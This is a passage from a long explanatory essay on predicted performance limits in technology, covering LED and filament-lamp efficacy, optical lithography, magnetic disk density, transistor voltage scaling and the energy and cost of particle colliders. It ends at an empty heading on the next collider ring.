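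At low current, phosphor-converted LEDs have much less room to improve. Cool-white packages of 240 lm/W were in production in 2020, and the International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's 2025 example of a top package reaches 242, about 3 percent below the projected ceiling of 250. *LED Materials and Devices R&D Meeting* (Pattison, Lee and Donnelly, 2022) reports that experts the department consulted in August 2022 agreed that blue chips had levelled off at their best operating conditions. *Lighting Research and Development Opportunities* (Merrill, 2024) puts LEDs about 50 percent away from their physical limits over a broader range of colours and conditions. That gap is larger because green chips and high-current operation are further from their limits than blue chips at low current.

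Most lamps on sale are far below either ceiling. In November 2025, only 1 percent of the light sources in the European Union's product register exceeded 210 lm/W, and more than half gave less than 110. Nearly all of them were LEDs, so the difference isn't due to physical limits. Cheaper lamps lose efficiency by running fewer chips at higher currents, and the power supply and fitting waste some energy too. The Alliance also reports that governments cut support for lighting research from about 2023, which makes a breakthrough in green LEDs less likely soon.

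### An attempt to revive the filament

The limit of around 50 lm/W assumes that all of the filament's radiation leaves the lamp. In *Tailoring high-temperature radiation and the resurrection of the incandescent source*, Ilic, Bermel and colleagues (2016) reduced this loss by surrounding a flat filament, cut from a sheet of tungsten, with filters that let visible light through but reflected infrared back. The filament reabsorbed the infrared, so it needed less electricity to stay hot. Physics Today's *Recycling light* (2016) notes that reflecting infrared back to the filament wasn't a new idea. The team's filters worked for light arriving from a wide range of angles, and the filament's flat shape helped it absorb the reflected infrared.

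The device reached an estimated luminous efficiency of 6.6 percent, according to *High Temperature Thermal Photonics* (2020). With 683 lm/W as 100 percent, that is about 45 lm/W, three times the efficacy of an ordinary bulb and about what an ideal hot body would give at tungsten's melting point. The team thought that 40 percent, or about 270 lm/W, was possible. This is good evidence that the infrared loss was a method limit, but the filament still evaporated because it had to be very hot.

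MIT News' *A nanophotonic comeback for incandescent bulbs?* compared the prototype to some compact fluorescent and LED bulbs, but the comparison was fair only for the less efficient ones. White LED packages had reached 85 lm/W about six years earlier. A revived filament bulb would have had to overtake LEDs, which were already well ahead and still improving, while governments were phasing out ordinary filament bulbs. The United States banned the sale of most of them in August 2023.

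### How long the plateau lasted, and who could have seen its end

The ordinary filament bulb stayed between about 12 and 16 lm/W from 1920 until that ban, a little over a century. Sood and colleagues estimated an average wait of only 20 years between jumps for incandescent lamps. But for white electric lamps as a whole, the first plateau lasted less than two decades, because fluorescent tubes went on sale in 1938.

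The price of light hardly levelled off, because electricity became much cheaper during the decades when the efficacy of filament bulbs was flat. At 12 lm/W, a kilowatt-hour gives 12,000 lumen-hours of light, and halving the price of electricity makes light cheaper by as much as doubling the bulb's efficacy. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, traced the price of light itself back to Babylonian times. He chose lighting because people have always wanted the same thing from it, however much lamps have changed. Conventional price indexes follow the goods people buy, such as candles, kerosene and electricity, and can miss the fall in price when a household switches to something that gives far more light for the money. Nordhaus calculated that such indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth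 century.

LEDs, which eventually replaced the filament, came from semiconductor research and had been used for decades as small indicator lights. The first white LEDs, in 1996, gave about 5 lm/W, less than half as much as a bulb from 1920, so anyone who followed only the best lamps on the market would have ignored them.

A curve fitted to filament data would have correctly predicted the progress of filament lamps but badly underestimated how much lighting as a whole would improve. An engineer in the 1930s could have learned more from physics, by calculating that a bulb at 15 lm/W reached only about 6 percent of even Murphy's lowest maximum for white light, and that the hot wire was the obstacle. That would have been a good reason to expect something better eventually, but the engineer couldn't have used it to predict that gallium nitride would be the solution or when it would arrive.

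Forecasts became more useful once white LEDs existed. *R&D Challenges*, a page from the US Department of Energy's lighting programme archived in 2012, put the practical maximum for LED packages at around 250 lm/W. The department expected the industry to reach that level by about 2020, and it used the same maximum for phosphor-converted LEDs ten years after the page was archived. In 2017 it projected 218 lm/W for typical cool-white packages by 2020, according to LEDs Magazine's *US DOE publishes 2017 SSL R&D plan for LED and OLED technology*. The best low-current packages reached 240 lm/W in 2020, but the figure at the department's standard current was 185 lm/W.

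## Predicted limits in chips and disk drives: which were avoided and which were real

Engineers have forecast the limits of computer hardware less accurately than those of LEDs. From the 1970s onwards, they repeatedly predicted the smallest feature that light could print on a chip, or the most data that would fit on a square inch of magnetic disk, and products later passed nearly all of these predicted limits. One limit, on the voltage at which transistors switch, did hold, and it is the main reason processor clock speeds have risen so little since 2004.

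### How small can light print?

To make a chip, a manufacturer coats a slice of silicon, called a wafer, with a resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A machine shines light through a patterned mask, and a lens projects the pattern onto the wafer. The exposed resist washes away, and what remains guides the next manufacturing step. The manufacturer repeats this for each layer of the chip. This process is optical lithography, and its main performance metric is the smallest feature a machine can print:

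smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the resist and the factory's control over the process.

*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) uses interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to explain why forecasts of the end of optical lithography kept failing. The first confident forecast dates from 1977, when machines used light of 436 nanometres and an aperture of about 0.167. With k₁ at about 1, their smallest feature was 2.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Experts thought that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres were impractical and that the aperture could not grow, which put the limit at 240/0.167 nanometres, or 1.44 micrometres. They expected smaller features to require X-rays or electron beams.

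The fixed aperture looked like a consequence of physics. A lens with a larger aperture prints finer features, but its image stays sharp over a shorter distance:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Wafers aren't perfectly flat, and chipmakers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ = 1, this means

0.5 × wavelength / NA² ≥ 3 × wavelength / NA, so NA ≤ 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167

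The wavelength cancels out, so the limit on the aperture seemed to apply to any light source. But the figure of 3 was based on what factories needed at the time. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. The leading machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors and could not go much beyond 0.167. Machines with glass lenses could, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon made much better lenses than experts had thought possible. By 1994, better resists and tighter process control had also cut k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

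Experts had by then moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to lose its lead within three or four years. IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. SemiWiki gives three reasons why X-ray lithography failed. The machines needed a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, as their light source. Their masks were thin membranes that had to carry the pattern at full size, while optical machines shrink the pattern on the way to the wafer. And the investment was based on the false assumption that light could not print features below 0.25 micrometres.

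### Water, then extreme ultraviolet

Chipmakers moved instead to ultraviolet lasers, first at 248 nanometres and then at 193, and the industry planned to use 157 nanometres next. According to The Fab's *Lithography Wars*, Burn Lin of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC told a workshop in July 2002 that this plan was a fantasy. Lin proposed putting water between the lens and the wafer instead. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 for this light, which shortens the wavelength from 193 to 134 nanometres and makes apertures of 1.35 practical. With k₁ at 0.28, such a machine prints features of

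0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

For evenly spaced lines, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, because the lens has to collect at least two of the beams that the mask splits the light into. In an abstract for a 2026 lithography workshop, Ronald Goossens puts k₁ below 0.30 for the most demanding layers that chipmakers print with deep-ultraviolet light, so it can fall only slightly further. But a chipmaker can halve the spacing by printing every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another. This takes more masks and steps for each layer, and Semiconductor Digest partly blames the expense for the slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

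Forecasters underestimated 193-nanometre light too. Another article in Semiconductor Digest predicted that it would last until the 70-nanometre, or perhaps the 65-nanometre, generation of chips. Schirmer (2018), in *Parallel Architecture Hardware and General Purpose Operating System Co-design*, put the limit of ordinary ultraviolet production at 32 nanometres, reached in about 2012. By 2018 TSMC was using 193-nanometre light to make its 7-nanometre chips. These generation names no longer match any dimension on the chip and exaggerate how small the features are, but the transistors were still far denser than those of the 32-nanometre generation.

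The replacement, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, also arrived late. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. They produce it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. In December 2002 the journalist Hank Hogan reported that the industry expected its most advanced machines to use EUV by the end of the decade. EE Journal (2014) noted that EUV had received enormous investment and still hadn't arrived. Samsung and TSMC began large-scale production with it only around 2019. Forecasters had expected the switch too early because they underestimated the old method and were too optimistic about its successors.

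| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine of 1977 | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,600 |
| Limit forecast in 1977 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| 193 nm with water | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 |

ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, shipped the first high-aperture machine to Intel in December 2023. Depth of focus is again a problem, now at a smaller scale. By the formula above, it falls from 62 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33 to 22 nanometres at 0.55. Each exposure also covers only half the usual area, so a large chip may need two exposures joined together.

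The price of lithography machines may stop the trend before optics does. Henderson reports that the machines cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million in 1994. A high-aperture EUV machine costs about $380 million. TSMC said in 2025 that its A14 generation, planned for 2028, would not need one, which suggests that repeated exposures on older machines were still cheaper for TSMC. Researchers are looking at even shorter wavelengths and at beams of helium atoms, but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* describes how much supporting technology these methods still lack.

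### Why small magnets forget

A disk drive stores each bit as a patch of magnetised grains on a spinning disk. The usual performance metric is areal density, the number of bits per square inch. Density grew by an average of 41 percent a year from IBM's first drive, which stored 2,000 bits per square inch, to 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*.

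Early forecasts of the limit on magnetic storage density were far too low. Thompson and Best, in *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, written at IBM in 2000, list three forecasts, of 2, 7 and 130 million bits per square inch. The best drives of the time already stored nearly a hundred times the highest figure. Those forecasts were based on engineering difficulties, but Thompson and Best thought the next obstacle was more fundamental because it came from heat.

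Each grain acts like a tiny bar magnet that can point in either of two opposite directions. To flip, it has to cross an energy barrier KV, where V is the grain's volume and K is its anisotropy, a measure of how strongly the material resists a change of direction. Heat constantly jostles the grain with a typical energy kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. The average wait before heat alone flips the grain is roughly

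wait ≈ 1 nanosecond × e^(KV/kT)

The superparamagnetic limit is the recording density at which magnetic grains become too small to be stable. Heat can flip a grain's magnetisation if it overcomes an energy barrier, KV, where K is the magnetic anisotropy energy per unit volume and V is the grain's volume. When KV is 40 times the thermal energy kT, the average wait for a flip is about seven years. Halving the grain's volume lowers KV to 20kT and the wait to half a second. *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording* (Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2012) puts the practical requirement at 60kT or more, because neighbouring bits and other disturbances lower the barrier.

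Drive makers can't keep the grains large and put fewer in each bit, because the edges of a bit follow the irregular outlines of its grains, and with only a few grains the signal becomes too noisy to read. In the past, engineers shrank everything together. Halving every dimension quadruples the density, but it also reduces each grain's volume and, in the same material, its energy barrier to one eighth.

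Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, simulated this process and projected a limit of about 36 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch. They considered only longitudinal recording, the method used in every drive then on sale, in which the magnets lie flat along the track. They also limited K to what existing write heads could manage, because a material that is more resistant to heat is also harder to write.

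Thompson and Best estimated a similar figure, about 40 gigabits per square inch, if engineers kept shrinking everything in proportion. But they doubted that engineers would, and they considered alternatives. Materials with a stronger resistance to flipping could raise the stored energy. Bits were then about 16 times as wide as they were long, and squarer ones would allow larger grains. Better error-correcting codes could double the density by tolerating a noisier signal. They expected such changes to bring longitudinal recording to 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch.

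They were right. ScienceBlog's *Perpendicular Recording* carries a statement from about 2005 in which the drive maker Hitachi reported that longitudinal recording had passed 100 gigabits and would become unreliable much beyond 120. The 1997 bound was too low by a factor of about three, but the physical effect behind it was real and arrived within a decade.

### Standing the magnets up and heating them

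In perpendicular recording, the magnets point into and out of the disk. According to the Computer History Museum's *Perpendicular Magnetic Recording arrives*, this roughly doubles the field that the head can apply, so the disk can use smaller grains and materials that are harder to flip. Shun-ichi Iwasaki had championed the idea in Japan since the 1970s, but Thompson and Best scathingly summed up the results as scores of doctoral theses and a few thousand papers. At the recording densities of the year 2000, perpendicular recording was no better than longitudinal. A company that switched would have lost time to rivals whose products doubled in density every 18 months.

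The case for switching to perpendicular recording grew stronger once longitudinal recording reached its density limit. Participants at an industry workshop in 1995, held after an early version of Charap's prediction, had already recognised that perpendicular recording could reach higher densities. Toshiba's first perpendicular drive, in 2005, stored 133 gigabits per square inch, and the densest drives reached 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per square inch in 2014.

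Density then almost stopped growing. A 2021 Seagate drive averaged 1,146 gigabits per square inch, according to StorageNewsletter's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?*, a gain of about 2 percent a year since 2014. The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* reports that drive capacities grew in this period mainly because manufacturers fitted more disks into each drive and filled it with helium. The drive shortage after Thailand's 2011 floods doesn't explain the stall, because it ended years before 2021. Drive makers again faced the three conflicting requirements that Richter and colleagues describe: small grains for a clean signal, a high K to keep small grains stable, and a K low enough for the head to write.

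Heat-assisted recording relaxes the third requirement. A laser warms a spot on the disk for less than a nanosecond. Even a grain with a very high K becomes easy to flip near its Curie temperature, above which a material is only weakly magnetic. The spot then cools and the grain keeps its new direction. RCA engineers filed a patent on the principle in 1954, and Seagate began work on it in the late 1990s. According to Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* (2026), Seagate kept saying from around 2016 that large-scale production would begin the following year. It began in 2024. Much of the delay came from the tiny part that focuses the heat, which was unreliable, and from the disk's magnetic film, which had to survive repeated heating.

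Seagate (2026) announced in March that it was shipping drives of up to 44 terabytes to two large cloud companies, with more than 4 terabytes on each disk. The 2021 drive held 2 terabytes per disk, so the density has probably risen to about 2.3 terabits per square inch or more, over 60 times the 1997 bound. Western Digital plans a 40-terabyte drive for 2026 with 11 disks that uses no heat. It improves perpendicular recording with an electric current in the write head and overlaps the tracks like roof tiles. In 2023 the Computer History Museum judged perpendicular recording on its own to be nearly exhausted at 1.2 terabits per square inch, but the Western Digital drive should reach close to 2 terabits.

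Heat-assisted recording has its own limit. A grain has to be hot to accept a new direction, but heat also makes some grains settle in the wrong one. Richter and colleagues calculate the chance of such an error as

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2E/kT))

where E is the energy of the grain in the head's magnetic field. To keep errors to 1 percent, E must be at least 2.3 times kT at the moment of writing, and a smaller grain has a smaller E. For a disk that uses heat and stores each bit on a single grain, they arrive at an upper bound of 20 terabits per square inch, about nine times the density of the 2026 drives.

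Drive makers may struggle to get that far. Trantham (2026), in *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, reports that Seagate has demonstrated 7 terabytes per disk in the laboratory, and that a bit at 3 terabits per square inch measures 21 by 10 nanometres. Iron-platinum grains small enough for such bits lose some of their magnetisation and K, and their Curie temperatures vary more from grain to grain. In *The nanomarvels enabling the AI era*, Seagate expects a demonstration of 10 terabytes per disk by 2028, but its history of delays is a reason to treat the date with caution.

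### The voltage limit that held

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. A transistor is a switch with a control electrode, the gate. Each time it switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, so a chip's dynamic power, the power it spends on switching, is

P = C V² f

multiplied by the fraction of transistors that switch in each cycle. C is the total capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Dennard's rules shrink every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, which keeps the electric fields inside the transistor constant. If each length falls to about 0.7 of its former value, the changes are:

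| Quantity | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

For about three decades, each generation could therefore have twice as many transistors and run about 40 percent faster. If designers followed the rules, this added little heat per square millimetre, but they often let power rise anyway because faster chips sold well. If the voltage stops falling and designers keep raising the frequency, heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

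The voltage did stop falling, because of what happens when a transistor is off. An energy barrier then holds back the electrons, but some have enough thermal energy to cross it anyway. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, and lowering it also lowers the barrier in the off state. The number of electrons that can cross a barrier grows exponentially as the barrier falls, so the current in the off state rises tenfold for every threshold cut of

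(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at room temperature

where q is the charge of an electron. This is the best case, and real transistors leak somewhat more. The same exponential function that governs the stability of a magnetic grain is at work here.

Suppose a chip has a billion transistors and each leaks a billionth of an ampere when it is off. With a 1-volt supply, the chip wastes 1 watt. Lowering the threshold voltage by 60 millivolts raises the waste to 10 watts, and a 120-millivolt cut raises it to 100 watts. Designers could lower only the supply voltage, but the chip would be slower because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

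Dennard's paper had already noted that this leakage would not scale with everything else. The leakage was so small at first that it mattered little for a long time. Lowering the threshold voltage from 0.8 to 0.3 volts multiplies it about 200 million times, and chips could tolerate most of that increase, but by the early 2000s they could not tolerate much more. Supply voltages had by then fallen from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt, and they have fallen only slowly since.

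Clock speeds levelled off at the same time. Intel's fastest personal-computer processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and at 3,800 in 2004, an increase of about 40 percent a year. Over the next 20 years, the highest speed rose about 2.5 percent a year, to 6,200 megahertz, which chips hold only in short bursts. Schirmer dates the thermal limit to around 2005 and notes that Intel dropped single-core development in 2004 in favour of chips with several processor cores.

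In 1996 Andrew Grove, then head of Intel, forecast a processor for 2011 with a billion transistors and a clock speed of 10 gigahertz. Intel sold processors with a billion transistors in 2011, but they ran at less than 4 gigahertz. Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for decades, and Grove extended both trends, but only the rise in clock speed depended on the voltage continuing to fall.

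The 60-millivolt figure is a method limit, by the definitions used for solar cells and lamps, because some switches can beat it. A transistor cooled with liquid nitrogen to 77 K needs only about 15 millivolts for the same tenfold change, but cooling takes money and energy. In tunnel transistors, electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it, which filters out the most energetic ones. Laboratories have built some that beat 60 millivolts, but they generally carry too little current to be fast. Thermodynamics also leaves room for improvement, since a present-day transistor uses thousands of times more energy to switch than the minimum required to erase a bit. The 60-millivolt limit has lasted for two decades because nobody has found another method that is as fast, cheap and easy to manufacture.

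### Denser chips at the same speed

Transistors continued to shrink, though engineers had to change their materials and shape. A thin layer of insulation separates a transistor's gate from the current it controls. By the early 2000s this layer of silicon dioxide was about 1.2 nanometres, or a few atoms, thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. In 2007 Intel replaced it with an insulator based on hafnium. This "high-k" material has a higher dielectric constant (k), so a thicker layer gives the gate the same control with much less tunnelling.

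A transistor's gate used to sit on top of the silicon channel that carries current. As transistors shrank and the channel became very short, current could leak beneath the region the gate controlled. In 2011 Intel began standing the channel up as a thin fin with the gate on three sides. Samsung in 2022 and TSMC in 2025 began producing transistors in which the gate surrounds the channel. These designs bring the leakage of a real transistor closer to the 60-millivolt ideal, so the supply voltage can be slightly lower. They don't pass the ideal, because electrons still have to cross a thermal barrier.

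Transistor density has risen far more than clock speed, as two chips show. An Intel Pentium 4 of 2004 had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre and ran at up to 3.4 gigahertz when it went on sale. Apple's M1 chip of 2020 ran at 3.2 gigahertz but had about 134 million transistors per square millimetre, a doubling roughly every 2.3 years. The comparison slightly overstates the gain in density because the M1 has a larger share of tightly packed circuits, but that cannot account for a 120-fold difference.

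Some parts of a chip no longer shrink at this rate. TSMC's standard memory cell occupied 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre generation and the same area in the main version of its 3-nanometre generation. Such memory takes up much of a chip's area, so the total number of transistors now grows more slowly than the best figures for logic circuits suggest.

The trend in cost per transistor, a separate metric, has weakened more. For decades, a wafer of each new generation cost only somewhat more than one of the last and held about twice as many transistors, so each transistor became much cheaper. Extra exposures and EUV machines then made wafers much more expensive. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that a TSMC wafer cost about $9,300 in the 7-nanometre generation and $17,000 in the 5-nanometre one. By their estimate, the newer wafer cost 1.8 times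 as much. TSMC said its logic density was also 1.8 times as high, so the cost per transistor stayed about the same.

Milind Shah of Google told a conference in 2023 that cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, around 2012. Intel maintained during the 2010s that its own was still falling. The disagreement is hard to settle because manufacturers keep their costs secret and a buyer's price includes the manufacturer's profit. TSMC promised that its 2-nanometre generation would fit only about 15 percent more transistors per unit of area than the previous one. News reports in 2025 put the increase in wafer price at anywhere from 10 to more than 50 percent, so the cost per transistor has probably stayed flat or risen. Buyers still benefit from newer transistors because they use less energy.

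### How to test a predicted limit

One way to find a limit's assumptions is to write it as a formula and ask what fixes each quantity. In the 1977 forecast for lithography, the aperture was fixed by factories' habits and the lenses then available, and both could change. In the condition for stable grains, k is a constant of nature and the drive's surroundings largely determine the temperature T, but engineers can choose a material with a higher K. The 60-millivolt formula contains only k, q and T. Engineers can't change k or q, and lowering T means refrigerating the chip. They could have seen this strong reason to take the limit seriously decades before clock speeds stalled.

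Whether a limit can be avoided also depends on whether it applies to the task or only to one design. The bound of 36 gigabits per square inch applied to disks whose magnets lie flat, and the limit of 1.44 micrometres applied to a machine with a small aperture. The bound of 20 terabits covers a much larger class of magnetic disks, including ones nobody can yet manufacture, so it should be harder to avoid. It does not apply to other ways of storing data.

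The cost and delay of changing an assumption matter as much as whether it can be changed. Thompson and Best handled this well for the near term by listing the available changes and estimating how much each would help, and their range proved correct. Heat-assisted recording took 70 years to go from patent to mass production, and density barely rose in the last decade of that period. In 2014, it would have been correct to forecast a long slowdown but not a permanent failure.

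The number of predicted limits that engineers have avoided is weak evidence that they will avoid the next one, because failed forecasts get more attention than correct ones. Companies like to recount them. The Hitachi statement mentions a 1970s limit of 25 million bits per square inch to praise the ingenuity of engineers. Henderson chose to study optical lithography because it had lasted so unexpectedly long. Few people write about the limits of abandoned methods such as X-ray lithography.

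Belief in a limit can also make a wrong prediction look correct. Henderson argues that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because companies stop investing in a technology they expect to fail. If X-ray machines had replaced optical ones in the 1980s, historians could have attributed the change to the wavelength of light, and nobody would have learned that the 1.44-micrometre limit was wrong. A fair estimate of how often predicted limits hold would need a list of forecasts collected when people made them, including those for technologies that later disappeared.

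## Particle accelerators: when the next step costs more than governments will pay

Governments pay for particle colliders because nobody can sell what colliders produce, whereas chipmakers pay for expensive new machines by selling chips. Physicists have designed a collider with six times the energy of the largest existing one, and no known law of physics prevents it from being built. The first stage alone would cost about $17 billion, which governments have not agreed to pay.

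A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and makes them collide. Some of the energy turns into new particles. Creating heavier particles takes more energy, so collision energy is the main performance metric. Physicists measure it in billions of electronvolts (GeV) or trillions of electronvolts (TeV).

### Why more energy needs a bigger ring

In a circular collider, particles pass through the same metal cavities on every lap, and an electric field in each cavity gives them a push. Magnets bend their path around the ring. Particles with more momentum are harder to bend, so the field has to rise as they gain energy. The strongest field the magnets can hold therefore sets the limit:

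momentum (GeV/c) = 0.3 × field (tesla) × bending radius (metres)

Close to the speed of light, c, a momentum in GeV/c is practically the same number as the energy in GeV. Shiltsev (2023), in *Ultimate Colliders*, gives a field of 8.3 tesla and a bending radius of 2,800 metres for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva:

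0.3 × 8.3 × 2,800 ≈ 7,000 GeV

That is 7 TeV per beam, or 14 TeV per collision. A circle of this radius has a circumference of 17.6 kilometres, but the tunnel is 26.7 kilometres long because detectors, cavities and other equipment take up a third of it.

A 100 TeV machine needs 50,000 GeV per beam. With 16-tesla magnets, about twice as strong as the LHC's, the bending radius is 50,000/(0.3 × 16), or about 10,400 metres. If bending magnets fill the same share of the tunnel as in the LHC, the ring is about 99 kilometres long. CERN's earlier design for such a machine had a 97.8-kilometre ring (Lamont, Shiltsev and Vedrine, 2025, *2025 FCC Week Summary*). With the LHC's own magnets, the ring would be about 190 kilometres long.

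### Why electron rings stopped growing in energy

A charged particle gives off radiation when its path bends. The energy it loses on each lap is proportional to

E⁴ / (m⁴ × radius)

where E is its energy and m its mass. Electrons are very light, so they lose a lot.

CERN's electron collider LEP, which used the LHC's tunnel until 2000, reached a collision energy of 209 GeV. At that energy, each electron lost about 3.4 GeV per lap, or 3 percent of its energy, and made over 11,000 laps a second. Doubling the beam energy in the same tunnel would have raised the loss 16-fold, to about a quarter of the electron's energy per lap. Keeping the loss at 3 percent at the doubled energy would have required a ring eight times as long. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and loses about a ten-trillionth as much energy at the same energy and radius, which is why the same tunnel could later hold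 beams of 7 TeV.

No electron collider has exceeded LEP's energy. *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025) puts the realistic maximum for an electron ring at about 350 GeV, the energy needed to make pairs of top quarks. Shiltsev puts the upper limit at around 1 TeV, where an electron would lose all its energy in a single lap.

Builders of electron rings turned from energy to luminosity, which measures how often particles collide, partly because energy was reaching a limit. Japan's KEKB ran at about a twentieth of LEP's energy but reached 210 times its peak luminosity. A straight collider avoids the radiation that limits a ring's energy, but particles pass through each accelerating cavity only once, so a single 1 TeV beam needs more than 30 kilometres of even the best superconducting cavities.

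### Ninety years of new methods

The physicist Stanley Livingston first plotted accelerator energy against time in the 1960s, according to *Terahertz Acceleration Technology Towards Compact Light Sources* (2019), and physicists still call this plot a Livingston chart. Many versions use equivalent beam energy, the energy a beam would need to produce the same collision by hitting a stationary target. *High Energy Colliders* reports that equivalent energy grew about 33-fold per decade for six decades. Because it rises with the square of collision energy, the collision energy of colliders grew about 5.7-fold per decade.

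Growth this fast needed a succession of methods. Ernest Lawrence's early cyclotron, 32 centimetres across, accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts. The protons spiralled outwards, so the magnet had to cover the whole disc. Synchrotrons later kept particles on one path by raising the magnetic field as the particles gained energy, so the magnets only had to cover a narrow ring. But the beam still spread out, which made bulky magnets necessary. According to *Collider Experiment*, physicists in the early 1950s believed this would limit such machines to around 10 billion electronvolts (10 GeV). In 1952 physicists showed that they could remove this limit by using magnets that keep the beam thin, squeezing it alternately in one direction and the other.

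Colliding beams came next, in the 1960s. When a 7 TeV proton hits a stationary one, only about 115 GeV is available to make new particles, because most of the energy goes into the forward motion of the debris. In a head-on collision between two such protons, all 14 TeV is available. Superconducting magnets then produced stronger fields than the roughly 2 tesla that iron and copper magnets can reach. The Tevatron, near Chicago, was the first accelerator to use them.

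| Proton collider | First year | Highest collision energy (TeV) | Ring (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, CERN | 1971 | 0.063 | 0.9 |
| SppS, CERN | 1981 | 0.91 | 6.9 |
| Tevatron, United States | 1987 | 1.96 | 6.3 |
| LHC, CERN | 2009 | 13.6 | 26.7 |

Collision energy rose 8.6-fold per decade from the ISR to the Tevatron and 2.4-fold per decade from the Tevatron to the LHC, so the slowdown dates from the late 1980s. AI Impacts, whose accelerator data end in 2010, marked earlier slow periods but not this one. *High Energy Colliders* predicted the LHC by 2005, a date that would have put the collider almost exactly on the old trend. If the trend had continued from there, the highest-energy collider of 2026 would reach about 550 TeV.

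Accelerators also became much cheaper relative to their energy. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 with the LHC. In 2008 prices, the cost per GeV of collision energy fell from about 60 million Swiss francs to 0.3 million, a factor of 200. But collision energy rose about 2,000-fold, so the LHC cost about ten times as much as the Proton Synchrotron.

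### The Superconducting Super Collider

The United States tried to get well ahead of the trend with the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, which was to have an 87-kilometre ring and a collision energy of 40 TeV, 20 times the Tevatron's. When President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987, the Department of Energy put the cost at $4.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The department's 1987 estimate to Congress, which included expected inflation, was $5.3 billion. In 1991 the department raised that figure to $8.25 billion.

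In June 1993 Congress's auditors put the project's total cost above $11 billion (Rezendes, 1993, *Federal Research*). The department had left out $1.2 billion that it expected to come from outside the project's construction budget, including about $543 million for the detectors. The government also wanted to reduce annual spending by spreading the work over three more years, which would add at least $1.6 billion in inflation and overheads. The laboratory calculated that it could never finish under a federal limit of $550 million a year, because inflation and overheads would consume most of the money after 2000. A limit on annual spending can therefore prevent a project from being finished even when its original total cost looks affordable.

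Foreign money was missing too. The department wanted $1.7 billion from other countries and had received about $15 million by late 1992.

In 1989, the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to build the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). In October 1993 it voted 282 to 143 to end the project, as AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) records, and negotiators from both chambers agreed two days later. The government had spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel. Congress redirected that year's $640 million to closing the site.

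The House debate over the collider was mostly about money. In AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993), Jim Slattery, who led the opposition, cited a $300 billion budget deficit, and Fred Upton called the collider "a want, not a need". Sherwood Boehlert objected that one project in one subfield was taking $11 billion while federal agencies rejected more than two thirds of scientists' grant applications. Supporters answered that health research alone received over $10 billion every year.

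The historian Riordan (2016) also blames poor management and the end of the Cold War for the collider's cancellation, but concludes that the project was too large for one country. Riordan and two co-authors estimate that building on an empty site in Texas, instead of next to an existing laboratory, added about $2 billion to the cost. Riordan thinks that a 20 TeV machine would probably have survived, and that the choice of 40 TeV was mainly political, because a smaller American collider would have been too similar to the one CERN was planning.

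Nobody can test that, but the LHC's history supports it. It also went over budget, and its full price approached $10 billion, but CERN already had the tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed it, more than 20 countries had committed money, and its governing council did not have to defend the project in a yearly vote. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) puts more weight on willingness to see the project through, and notes that CERN cut its permanent staff by about 800 to absorb the cost. Both explanations imply that the spending limit depends on who pays and how, as well as on the total price.

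### The next ring

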